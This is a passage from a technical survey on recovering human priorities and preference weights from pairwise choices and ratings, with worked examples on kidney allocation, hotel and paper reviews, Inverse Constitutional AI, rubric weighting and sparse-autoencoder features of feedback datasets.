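The fit predicts the more common choice in every kind of pair it was trained on. It also implies that about two units of the second attribute make up for one of the first, which is false for this person. With enough data, the researcher could see the problem in the win rates, which are all equal here. Under the additive model, an option that is better on both attributes should win more often than an option that is better on only one.

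The kidney participants' error rate varied with the difficulty of the pair. They departed from their usual choice 12 to 14% of the time in the hard pairs, but only 1% of the time in one easy pair and less than 1% in the other two. This fits the additive model, in which errors are more common when the weighted sums are close. It also fits people who base each choice on a single attribute, but not always the same one. Switching attributes would change their choice more often in a hard pair, where the attributes lead to different patients, than in an easy pair, where most lead to the same one. Asking people after each choice which attribute decided it would help separate these explanations.

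### Ignoring small differences

Goswami and colleagues find strict priority unreasonable mainly when differences are tiny, since few people would let one extra day of life outweigh everything else. They describe a remedy that the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1969, in which the most important attribute decides only if the options differ on it by more than a threshold. Otherwise, the next attribute decides. One interviewee described almost this rule, putting years of life first and considering dependents "only if the first factor is close".

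This rule can produce cycles. Suppose a person ignores differences of five years or less.

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

A and B are close on years, so the person chooses A, who has one more dependent. The person chooses B over C for the same reason. But C would gain eight more years than A, which is above the threshold, so the person chooses C over A. No scores for the three patients can reproduce these choices, however years and dependents are counted. If the person errs equally often in each pair and the researcher collects the same number of choices for each, the Bradley–Terry model gives the patients equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair.

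The cycle test described for Chatbot Arena votes would detect this pattern if the data contain all three pairs. How often people choose in cycles is uncertain. Tversky found cycles in choices between gambles, but Goswami and colleagues note that later experiments did not conclusively support his finding.

### When a linear fit reverses the order

Non-linear preferences can also make the less important of two criteria look more important. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, prove this for evaluations in which people score an item on several criteria and overall. These scores contain more information than pairwise choices, because each overall score directly gives the value of one combination of criterion scores.

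Their proof uses two yes-or-no criteria and assumes people never err. Meeting only the first criterion earns an overall score of 0.25, meeting only the second earns 0, and meeting both earns 1. The first criterion is more important in that it is worth more alone. Now suppose no item in the data meets only the second criterion.

| Criteria met | True overall score | Linear fit when "second only" is missing | Linear fit with equal numbers of each |
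|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

In the unbalanced data, the fitted weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so the second criterion looks three times as important as the first. These weights match every score. In the balanced data, the fitted weights are 0.50 and 0.25, which put the criteria in the right order but predict no score correctly.

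Kitch and Shah also show that a linear fit can find a difference in importance where none exists. Suppose each criterion is worth nothing alone and the two together are worth 1. If 300 items meet only the first criterion, 100 meet only the second and 200 meet both, the fitted weights are 0.18 for the first and 0.55 for the second. This 1:3 ratio comes entirely from the numbers of items, so swapping the 300 and the 100 would swap the weights.

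The same reversal can happen with pairwise choices. If the overall scores are Bradley–Terry scores, and people compare "first only" with "neither" and "both" with "first only", the log-odds are 0.25 and 0.75, and the attribute differences are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rank condition holds and the additive model fits perfectly, again with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The model predicts that an item meeting only the first criterion will beat an item meeting only the second 38% of the time, but the true figure is 56%. Meeting the rank condition therefore guarantees the right weights only if people's preferences are additive.

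A more flexible model doesn't supply the missing comparison. Kitch and Shah propose a method that assumes only that a better criterion score never lowers the overall score, and that moves towards a linear model when the data favour one. If the data also include items that meet neither criterion and score 0, the flexible version of their method assigns items that meet only the second criterion a score of 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1, which still puts the second criterion ahead of the first. The remedy is to collect items that meet only the second criterion.

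### How non-linear real ratings are

Kitch and Shah then applied their method to hotel reviews on Tripadvisor, where travellers rate six criteria and the whole stay from one to five stars. In 332,349 reviews from 2019, the flexible method's squared prediction error was 0.217, compared with 0.245 for linear regression. The flexible method did better because it captured nonlinear effects. With the other criteria at three stars, raising service from one star to two improved the overall rating more than the same step did for location or value. Raising any of the three from four stars to five hardly changed the overall rating.

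Their second example was 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Reviewers rated presentation, soundness and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. One more point on a criterion was associated with an overall rating about 0.4 points higher when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 points higher when they were at 3 or 4. A single weight for contribution would average effects that differ threefold. That weight would rise if the conference received stronger papers, even if reviewers judged them the same way.

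Neither example shows a reversal, and the theorem doesn't indicate how common reversals are. The reviews are also observational. A reviewer who likes a paper may raise all its criterion scores to match, so the pattern may partly reflect how people fill in forms.

### Priorities that pull in opposite directions

The additive model turns all the arguments for and against a patient into one number. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, keep the two sides apart. In their model, a person has several priorities, each with its own weight. For a given pair, the model adds up the weighted evidence for A from the priorities that favour A, and separately the weighted evidence for B. Call the totals E_A and E_B. There are two thresholds, t and c:

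- The person is indifferent if E_A + E_B is below t.
- The person is in conflict if E_A + E_B is at least t, but the gap between E_A and E_B is less than c(E_A + E_B).
- Otherwise, the person prefers the option with more evidence.

The table uses weights of 0.5 on years of life, 0.3 on dependents and 0.2 on waiting time. Differences run from −1 to 1, t is 0.2 and c is 0.3.

| Difference in (years, dependents, waiting) | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | E_A − E_B | State |
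|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Prefers A |
| (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | Indifferent |
| (1, −1, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | In conflict |

The additive model treats the last two rows as the same, because the weighted sum is 0.1 in both. Flanigan and Si show that standard models such as Bradley–Terry are the special case in which only this sum matters. Their definition of conflict requires evidence on both sides, so uneven agreement doesn't count as conflict, as it can under the formula for "incomparable" answers in reinforcement learning.

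They simulated people of this kind and a learner that chose each question to reveal as much as possible about the weights. When the simulated people were undecided but had to choose, they did so by strict priority, by a fixed bias or at random. The learner didn't account for this, and its errors were large by some measures and modest by others.

Forcing an answer can lead to wrong estimates of the weights. Suppose a person puts a weight of 0.4 on years of life and 0.6 on dependents. One patient is better by a full unit on years, and the other by a full unit on dependents. With c at 0.3, the person is in conflict. If the person always breaks deadlocks in favour of more years, a learner that assumes the chosen patient has the higher weighted total estimates the weight on years to be above 0.5. This reverses the order of the two priorities, and repeating the question doesn't correct it.

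In the simulations, the learner needed considerably fewer questions when people could say they were undecided, even when a single answer covered both conflict and indifference. In the example, a forced choice would at best show whether the weight is above or below 0.5. If c is known, a report of conflict puts the weight in a narrower range, between 0.35 and 0.65. The benefit depends on people using the answer as the model assumes. Someone who says "undecided" to avoid an unpleasant choice gives the learner a false range.

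People do express indecision when they are given that option. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared human answers in kidney studies with those of nine language models. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin. In 14 forced choices, people went against the majority 17% of the time, while the language models in the published comparison did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. A researcher who used these models in place of human annotators would therefore miss much of the disagreement and hesitation. Training the models on a small number of human decisions made them more likely to express indecision, but they still did not fully match when people hesitate.

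### Priorities that no single pair can show

Some priorities concern the pattern of decisions rather than any single decision. Suppose someone wants two regions to receive equal shares of the available kidneys. This priority favours patient A from the north over patient B from the south if the north has received too few of the earlier kidneys, and favours B if the north has received too many. A survey that shows only these two patients leaves out the earlier allocations. If the person averages over all possible earlier allocations, the two effects cancel, and the choice shows no sign of the priority.

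Flanigan and Si prove that these pairwise choices cannot identify the most extreme of these priorities, even when the researcher knows they might exist. The fitted weight on region would be zero, as it would be for someone who didn't care about fair shares. Milder versions have some effect on the choices, but a researcher who assumes that people judge each case independently can misinterpret it. The remedy is to ask people about whole policies and their overall results.

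### The case for linear weights

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) defends linear weights on practical grounds. It proves that if we assume only that people never consider more of an objective worse, finding the best outcome for even two people could require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Linear weights need far fewer questions, and the paper's heart transplant study used about 40 per participant.

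The researchers also gave language models the participants' earlier answers and any explanations they had offered in their own words. None of the language models predicted people's choices more accurately than the linear weights did. This is good evidence that the weights are useful for predicting choices, but weaker evidence that people decide by adding up weighted factors, since the language models may have made poor use of the explanations. A direct test would compare the linear model with strict-priority and threshold models on the same choices.

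The participants compared overall results of an allocation system, such as deaths on the waiting list and fairness, instead of individual patients. Linear weights may suit these comparisons better, because a threshold that matters for one patient, such as five years of waiting, has a smoother effect on an average over thousands of patients. Questions about overall results can also reveal a concern for fair shares that comparisons of two patients would miss. So the finding doesn't contradict the interviews about kidneys.

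Zilberstein and colleagues used the combined weights to design a new allocation policy. It achieved 95% of the best possible value, compared with 66% for the current American policy. But they calculated that value with the same linear weights, so the comparison shows how well the policy optimises for those weights and doesn't test whether the weights are right.

The Tripadvisor results support the defence where prediction is the goal. No rule of the kind Kitch and Shah allow could have removed more than a sixth of linear regression's squared error. Kitch and Shah suspect that linear regression may be good enough for predicting noisy scores. They recommend their own method for learning what evaluators value, because it removed 54% to 69% of the error that any such rule could have removed.

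The defence is weakest when someone reads the weights as trade-offs. In the example with 5% errors, the linear fit predicted the more common choice in every familiar pair but misjudged how much of one attribute would make up for the other. An auditor who wants to report a trade-off between, say, accuracy and brevity could fit the weights on ordinary pairs and then collect a few hundred choices on unusual ones. Some of these pairs should set a slight advantage in accuracy against a very large disadvantage in brevity. Others should have the same difference in accuracy, in some cases between two poor responses and in others between two good ones. If the weights predict those choices too, their ratio fairly describes the trade-off over the range tested.

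## Inverse Constitutional AI: recovering the principles as well as their weights

Every case so far started from a list of attributes that somebody chose, such as length, harmlessness or years of life gained. Such a list can leave out something people care about, so some researchers try to learn the attributes as well as their weights from the preference data.

Recovering the principles as well as their weights makes identification harder, because different attributes with different weights can produce exactly the same choices. Suppose an annotator puts a weight of 2 on accuracy (a) and 1 on brevity (b). A researcher could instead describe each response by the sum and difference of its two scores. Weights of 1.5 on the sum and 0.5 on the difference predict the same choices, since 1.5(a + b) + 0.5(a − b) = 2a + b. Accuracy and brevity are easier to understand, but no number of choices could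 show that the annotator was thinking in those terms.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2 of how easily one can guess the wrong principle. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase this in English. The other, which is longer, offers help and asks what "flurk" and "glooben" mean. The annotator preferred the longer response, and their written explanation was mostly about tone, describing the shorter response as "a little snarky". From the preference alone, an obvious guess would be that the annotator chose the longer response for its detail.

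### From choices to written principles

In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to give feedback on another model's responses. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction, from choices to principles:

1. A language model reads two responses and the human choice, then proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for many pairs.
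2. An algorithm groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. The algorithm keeps one principle from each group, at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to each pair. It votes for one of the responses or marks the principle as not relevant.
5. The algorithm compares the votes with the human choices. It drops principles that don't help to predict them or that apply to less than 10% of pairs, then ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

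To test the resulting constitution, the researchers give it to a language model and ask the model to predict choices on other pairs.

The last step ranks principles by net score, which depends on how often a principle applies as well as on its weight, so a principle with a small weight can rank above one with a large weight. For example, a principle that applies to 80% of pairs and predicts the preferred response correctly in 55% of those has a net score of 8 per 100 pairs, while one that applies to 10% of pairs and is correct in 85% of those has a net score of 7. If each principle acts alone, the log-odds of following it are 0.2 for the first and 1.7 for the second.

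Language models often predict human choices well without a constitution, because their own preferences are similar. Findeis and colleagues therefore also reversed the human choices in AlpacaEval, a dataset of comparisons between answers to instructions. The language model matched 34% of the reversed choices without a constitution, and 61% on new pairs with a constitution learned from 324 pairs. The principles therefore contained information about the choices, although always picking the opposite of what the model preferred without a constitution would have matched 66%.

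### The same principles, combined in different ways

A list of principles doesn't determine what to do when they conflict. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of combining principles on PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. They used six language models and selected 30 principles for each pairing of model and dataset.

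They also tried to improve the principles. Their refined method discards candidates that seldom apply or predict poorly on a small sample. A language model then rewrites each borderline candidate after seeing examples where it succeeded and failed. The table shows how often each approach predicted the human choice on new pairs, with 95% margins of error of about 2 to 3 percentage points.

| How the principles are combined | Original principles | Refined principles |
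|---|---|---|
| A language model reads them and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Many small decision trees together | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Majority vote is an additive model with equal weights, while following the most accurate applicable principle is a lexicographic rule. The language model's rule is unknown. The model may give some principles more weight, or use preferences of its own that aren't on the list. This could explain why refining the principles improved majority vote by 3.9 points but the language model by only 1.0.

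With the original principles, the language model and majority vote agreed on 73.4% of pairs. When they disagree, exactly one matches the human choice, and the accuracies in the table imply that the language model did so in 57% of disagreements. After refinement, the two agreed on 78.4% of pairs, and the language model matched the human choice in only 52% of disagreements. The two rules then predict human choices almost equally well but differ on about a fifth of pairs, so prediction accuracy provides little basis for deciding which rule, or which set of weights, describes the annotators.

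The shape of a fitted rule can also reflect the fitting method. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 16,384 end points to reproduce a majority vote among 29 principles, but only 59 to apply them in a fixed order of priority. Researchers keep trees small to make them readable and avoid fitting noise, so a tree may look like strict priorities even if people add up many considerations.

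Refinement can also hide a trade-off inside a principle. For example, one refined principle favours the most correct and complete information unless too much detail obscures accuracy. The judging model balances completeness against accuracy before it votes, so the principle's weight would not be a separate weight on either one.

### Different principles, similar accuracy

Two quite different lists of principles can predict people's choices about equally well. On PRISM, principles found by DeepSeek v3.1 predicted 65.7% of new choices, and principles found by GPT-4o-mini predicted 66.0%. The DeepSeek list emphasised relationships, understanding the user's concern and staying in character. The GPT-4o-mini list included inviting the user to elaborate, avoiding repetition and giving practical advice about cash flow. Clifford and colleagues picked these two lists because their accuracies were so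 close, so the example doesn't show how common such matches are.

It also doesn't show that both lists explain people's choices well. A language model made the final predictions and may have made many of them without relying on the lists. The median principle on the DeepSeek list applied to 2.3% of the training pairs, or about 18 of 800. Even if it were the only principle that mattered in those pairs, its estimated weight would have a standard error of at least 0.47.

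Choosing principles because they fit the data also exaggerates their weights. On AlpacaEval, the principles selected with DeepSeek were right 88% of the time on average when they applied to training pairs, but only 59% of the time on new pairs. A principle with those success rates would appear to have a weight of 2.0 in the training data and 0.4 in the new data. The median principle applied to about two of the 520 training pairs. Researchers can avoid this error by finding principles in one part of a dataset and estimating their weights in another.

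### Splitting, merging and double-counting

A principle's weight depends on how the list divides up what people care about. Suppose annotators put a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1.5 on a friendly tone, and the list contains both "select the more accurate response" and "select the response with fewer factual errors". If the judging model always votes the same way on both accuracy principles, logistic regression can identify only the sum of their weights, which is 2. A small penalty on large weights would split that sum evenly, giving each a weight of 1, and tone would appear to be the most important principle.

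Merging two principles, by contrast, makes the fitted weight depend on which pairs of responses people compare. Suppose people put a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on brevity, but the list combines them into "select the more accurate or concise response". If the responses differ only in accuracy in 80% of pairs and only in brevity in the rest, the merged principle has a fitted weight of 1.74. If those shares are reversed, the weight falls to 1.16, although people's preferences are the same.

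Overlap is worse when researchers simply count votes, because each rewording of a principle adds a vote. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this in rubrics. One response explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer opening hours. The other is less informative but contains a recommendation. Three criteria, worded slightly differently, reward that recommendation, so the less informative response gets the higher score.

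*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) splits broad criteria into narrower ones, removes near-duplicates and gives less weight to correlated criteria. This reduces double-counting but doesn't eliminate it. For example, if two criteria have a correlation of 0.9 and a third is unrelated to them, the paper's formula gives weights of 0.73, 0.73 and 1. The two overlapping criteria together get 1.45 times as much weight as the third, compared with twice as much under equal weighting.

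With GPT-4o as the judge, the correlation-based weights predicted 73.7% of about 10,200 human choices from Chatbot Arena, compared with 71.2% for equal weights and 72.6% for weights that a language model assigned directly. The correlation-based weights use no human choices, so they can't measure how much people care about a criterion. Two correlated criteria may both matter a great deal to people.

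Yang and colleagues instead ask a language model, for each prompt, which criterion in each pair is more important. They ask about each pair in both orders and treat the two criteria as equal if the answers conflict. If the comparisons are consistent, the criterion the model picks gets α times the weight of the other, where the researchers choose α. On six benchmarks, this raised accuracy over equal weighting by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points.

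They tuned α separately for each benchmark, but accuracy was stable for values of 2 and above. The benchmarks therefore support giving important criteria more weight, but don't show how much more. Overlap can also still be a problem, because an essential criterion outweighs three versions of a minor one only if α is above 3. And the weights are based on the language model's ratings of importance, which may differ from the priorities of the people who made the choices.

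### When the judging model misreads a principle

Even a good list produces wrong weights if the judging model applies it incorrectly. Clifford and colleagues had all six models vote on the same principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time for the original principles and 73.0% for the refined ones. One model asked twice agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, so some of the disagreement is randomness within a model and some comes from different readings of the same words. Excluding the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, raises average agreement on the original principles to 75.1%.

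If two models make independent errors equally often, 73% agreement implies that each is wrong about 16% of the time. Suppose people put a weight of 2 on accuracy, and one response in each pair is one unit more accurate. That response wins 88.1% of the time. But the response that a model labels as more accurate wins only 0.84 × 88.1% + 0.16 × 11.9% = 75.9% of the time, so the fitted weight is 1.15 instead of 2.

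The error can also produce a nonzero estimated weight for an attribute that nobody cares about. Suppose people put no weight on length, which is easy to measure correctly, but the more accurate response is one unit longer in 80% of pairs and one unit shorter in the rest. The table shows what happens when the model misjudges accuracy 16% of the time.

| What the researcher records about response A | A really is more accurate | A wins |
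|---|---|---|
| More accurate and longer | 95.5% | 84.6% |
| More accurate and shorter | 56.8% | 55.1% |

Logistic regression fits these results with a weight of 0.96 on accuracy and 0.75 on length. Length gets a weight because it helps predict when the model's accuracy ratings are wrong. From these weights, an auditor would wrongly report a substantial preference for long answers.

People can estimate the model's error rate by checking a random sample of its votes. In the simpler example, if the error rate is e, the true win rate is (observed rate − e)/(1 − 2e). With e = 0.16, this gives (0.759 − 0.16)/0.68 = 0.881, which restores the weight of 2. Agreement between models can't replace this check, because models that share a misunderstanding will agree on the wrong vote.

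### Finding features without looking at the choices

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find attributes with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the numerical representation of a text into features, few of which are active at once. They train it on the difference between the representations of the two responses in each pair. It learns 32 features per dataset, with about four active in an average pair.

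A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature, for example as "uses emojis". Another model applies each description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results correlate with the feature's values. They then estimate each feature's effect on choices with a separate logistic regression that controls for length.

The network doesn't see the human choices, so it can't select features that fit those choices by chance. But a feature's coefficient still includes the effects of other features correlated with it. The feature's description may also be inaccurate. Before the researchers removed weak descriptions, the average correlation between the descriptions and the features was only 0.33. So a precise coefficient for a feature can be a poor estimate of the weight people put on the attribute in its description.

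Movva and colleagues tested the features in several ways:

- **Prediction:** across seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing.
- **Annotators' explanations:** in 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment, a language model judged that 60.4% of people's written reasons matched at least one active feature. For four randomly chosen inactive features, the figure was 33.3%.
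- **Expert ratings:** three machine-learning researchers rated 47 features that predicted choices. Most of them found 41 helpful, and all 47 understandable.
- **Comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI:** of the top ten features from each of five datasets, 43 out of 50 had a statistically significant effect, compared with 28 out of 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI.

The comparison with people's explanations is the most relevant test of whether the features describe real reasons, but the 33.3% match rate for inactive features suggests that the judge was lenient. The other tests show that the features are useful, though features can be useful without matching what people had in mind.

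The way a feature is described affects the predictions drawn from it. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that the topic was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Annotators don't seem to have opposed sustainability itself, since 75% of them identified as politically centre or left. "Avoids irrelevant advice" might therefore be a better description, and it would lead to different predictions for a prompt about reducing waste.

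The number of attributes is also partly a choice. Increasing the number of features from 32 to 128 raised the number of distinct, well-described features in Community Alignment from 24 to 72, but across the datasets the extra features didn't improve prediction. An auditor could reasonably report either list, but the weights on the two lists would not be comparable.

### What a list can establish without exact weights

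A list of features can show which attributes differ enough between paired responses for people's choices to provide evidence about their weights. Movva and colleagues found that responses in PRISM often differ in whether they engage with a sensitive topic, while those in Community Alignment differ more in their content and values. A developer can check this before collecting any preferences.

A list can also reveal preferences that a developer wouldn't want a model to learn. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, and many of the refused requests were harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss in overall performance. They had used the feature to find pairs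 that taught the model to favour unsafe answers, without knowing the exact weight on refusals.

Applying the same list to several datasets can show where they conflict. In HH-RLHF, people tended to reject responses that went along with violent or illegal requests, which is the opposite of the pattern in Chatbot Arena. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares a fixed list of traits across datasets and finds that people favour politeness in MultiPref and PRISM but not in general Arena data. These differences matter to a developer who mixes such datasets, even if the size of each effect is uncertain.

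But a list of principles can't establish that annotators used them. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their principles only correlate with choices and that several constitutions may fit equally well. To try to get closer to people's reasons, Bell and colleagues derive principles from annotators' written explanations and add others from a survey about how AI should behave. Of 51 people, 41 preferred the resulting constitution to one from Inverse Constitutional AI for their own use. This doesn't show that the explanations revealed the annotators' reasons more accurately, since half of the principles came from the survey and people were judging which constitution they liked. Bell and colleagues agree that more than one list could still explain the same choices.

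Researchers can test competing principles by writing new pairs of replies in which each principle favors a different reply. For the message about the flurk, annotators could compare a short, friendly reply with a long, dismissive one. If they usually chose the short reply, a preference for detail alone could not explain their choices.
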